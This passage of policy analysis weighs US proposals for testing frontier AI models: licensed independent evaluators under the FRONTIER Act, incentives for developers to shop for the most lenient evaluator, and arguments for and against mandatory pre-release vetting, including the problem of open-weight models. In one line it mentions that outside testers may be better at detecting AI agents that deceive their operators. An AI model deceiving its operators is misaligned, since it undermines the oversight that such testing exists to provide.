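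Cantwell's framework would give government a larger role in testing. A committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might be best at testing whether a model can help design a weapon, while outside testers might be better at detecting agents that deceive their operators. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a separate bill without her. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, wanted "independent judges" of AI safety and a federal response to the patchwork of state laws.

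### Licensed evaluators and the lenient choice

In both Obernolte-Trahan proposals, the evaluators are "independent verification organisations", private bodies that need a government licence. Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, developed the idea. The government sets the outcome that evaluators must secure, and they compete to find better ways of checking it. Supporters hope this system will work faster than a public agency and keep politicians further from individual decisions.

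Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for a licence would submit its own plan, including its proposed benchmarks and methods and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. The required outcome is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves evaluators a great deal of judgement, because two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a cure for a disease justifies a small chance of disaster.

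Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. If Larkfield met both thresholds and hired Quill, it would have to give Quill unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Quill would report at least every six months, sending each report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time so that Larkfield could not soften the version officials read. Larkfield could redact the public version, but officials could challenge excessive redactions.

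These reports would not delay a launch. If Larkfield received Quill's report on 20 May, its written response would be due on 3 June, two days after Heron's release. Quill's opinion on the response would be due by 10 June and Larkfield's report to the Under Secretary by 19 June. The bill requires Larkfield to answer Quill's recommendations, but later regulations would determine when it must carry them out. Quill could start a faster process only by concluding that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which it would have to report to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

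Larkfield would also choose its evaluator. Suppose three organisations hold licences and test with 2 million, 20 million and 50 million tokens per task, and the Under Secretary has judged all three plans adequate. Larkfield would have a strong reason to pick the first, and the other two would have reason to shorten their tests to avoid losing more clients. The evaluators would compete to be the most lenient, and a licence would guarantee only the lowest standard that the Under Secretary had accepted.

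The bill has several defences against this. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and rules on conflicts of interest. An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Congress's audit office, the GAO, would report every year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry.

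The threat of losing a licence is weaker than it seems if officials rely on disasters to expose careless evaluators. If a careless evaluator had a 2% chance each year (an invented figure) of being exposed by the failure of a client's model, it would stay in business for 50 years on average. The bill also makes licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but immunity removes another reason to be careful.

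Repeat checks would catch carelessness much sooner. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce an evaluator's findings, but the bill doesn't say how often or require a different evaluator to do it. Random repeat checks and assigned evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, would make it much less worthwhile to look for a lenient evaluator.

### The case for mandatory vetting

Sexton's August 2026 memo goes further than either Obernolte-Trahan proposal. It argues that every frontier model should have to pass a check before its public release in the United States. The country already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology this way. A developer can leave a voluntary review at any time, and Sexton points out that neither proposal requires anyone to consider, before a model's release, whether to block it.

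Critics worry that mandatory vetting would give the government a veto over new models. Sexton replies, "That is already the status quo," citing the June directive as the main evidence. A law would at least require evidence and procedures for using a power that officials already exercise. This is a strong argument for a statute with limits, such as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. It is a weaker argument for requiring approval before every launch, because a model would then be blocked if officials did nothing, whereas under emergency orders it could launch.

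That difference makes delay the most obvious objection. The Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product, while developers release frontier models every few months. Sexton wants any decision to be time-limited and reversible where possible, and wants defenders of critical infrastructure to get models before the public does. It would help more to let developers launch if they had no answer by a set deadline. A 30-day review would still take up a third of a three-month release cycle if it began only when the model was finished. Testers could save time by starting on earlier snapshots, but their results would be somewhat less accurate.

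Political misuse is harder to prevent. A president who disliked a company could leave its application unanswered, which would create less of a written record than Lutnick's letter did. Sexton concedes that the current administration or a later one could use its authority over releases for reasons other than safety. Private evaluators would give the White House less control over the evidence, but under the FRONTIER Act a member of the president's cabinet still makes the final decision. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a judge offer better protection, and a vetting law would need all three from the start.

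The government also lacks the people to do the work. Sexton wants Congress to give the federal testing centre at least $100 million a year, several times its present budget, and the conservative America First Policy Institute has called for the same sum. Even if the government licensed private evaluators, it would still need staff who can tell a good testing plan from a bad one.

Testing would be hard even for a well-funded agency. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. An agency that had to decide anyway would block some safe models and allow some dangerous ones. This is a reason to phase the duty in, starting with risks such as hacking, where testers can see whether an attack worked, then extending it to risks that are harder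 to measure.

Opponents also fear that American developers would lose ground to foreign ones. Sexton's rule would cover any laboratory that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, including Chinese ones. But Chinese companies would not face such a check elsewhere, so American developers could lose customers abroad if the American review were slow. Unpredictable government action can also hurt American exports. The June shutdown hurt allied countries that had come to rely on Anthropic's models for cyber defence, Axios reported, and a foreign bank that lost Fable overnight has a reason to keep a supplier outside the United States. A review with fixed rules and a deadline might well do less harm to exports than another surprise letter.

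Open-weight models are the hardest case for any vetting law. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but not the downloaded copies of an open one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not an unconnected person running a downloaded copy. For American developers, this strengthens the case for checking a model before they publish its weights, because publication can't be undone. The bill moves toward this by treating the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, and Cantwell wants NIST's standards to cover open models.

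An American check can do much less about open models from abroad. It could keep a company from selling such a model in the United States, but criminals would still download it. Vetting would therefore give defenders time as long as the most capable models were closed or American. Defenders would have to use that time to repair their systems before an open model caught up.
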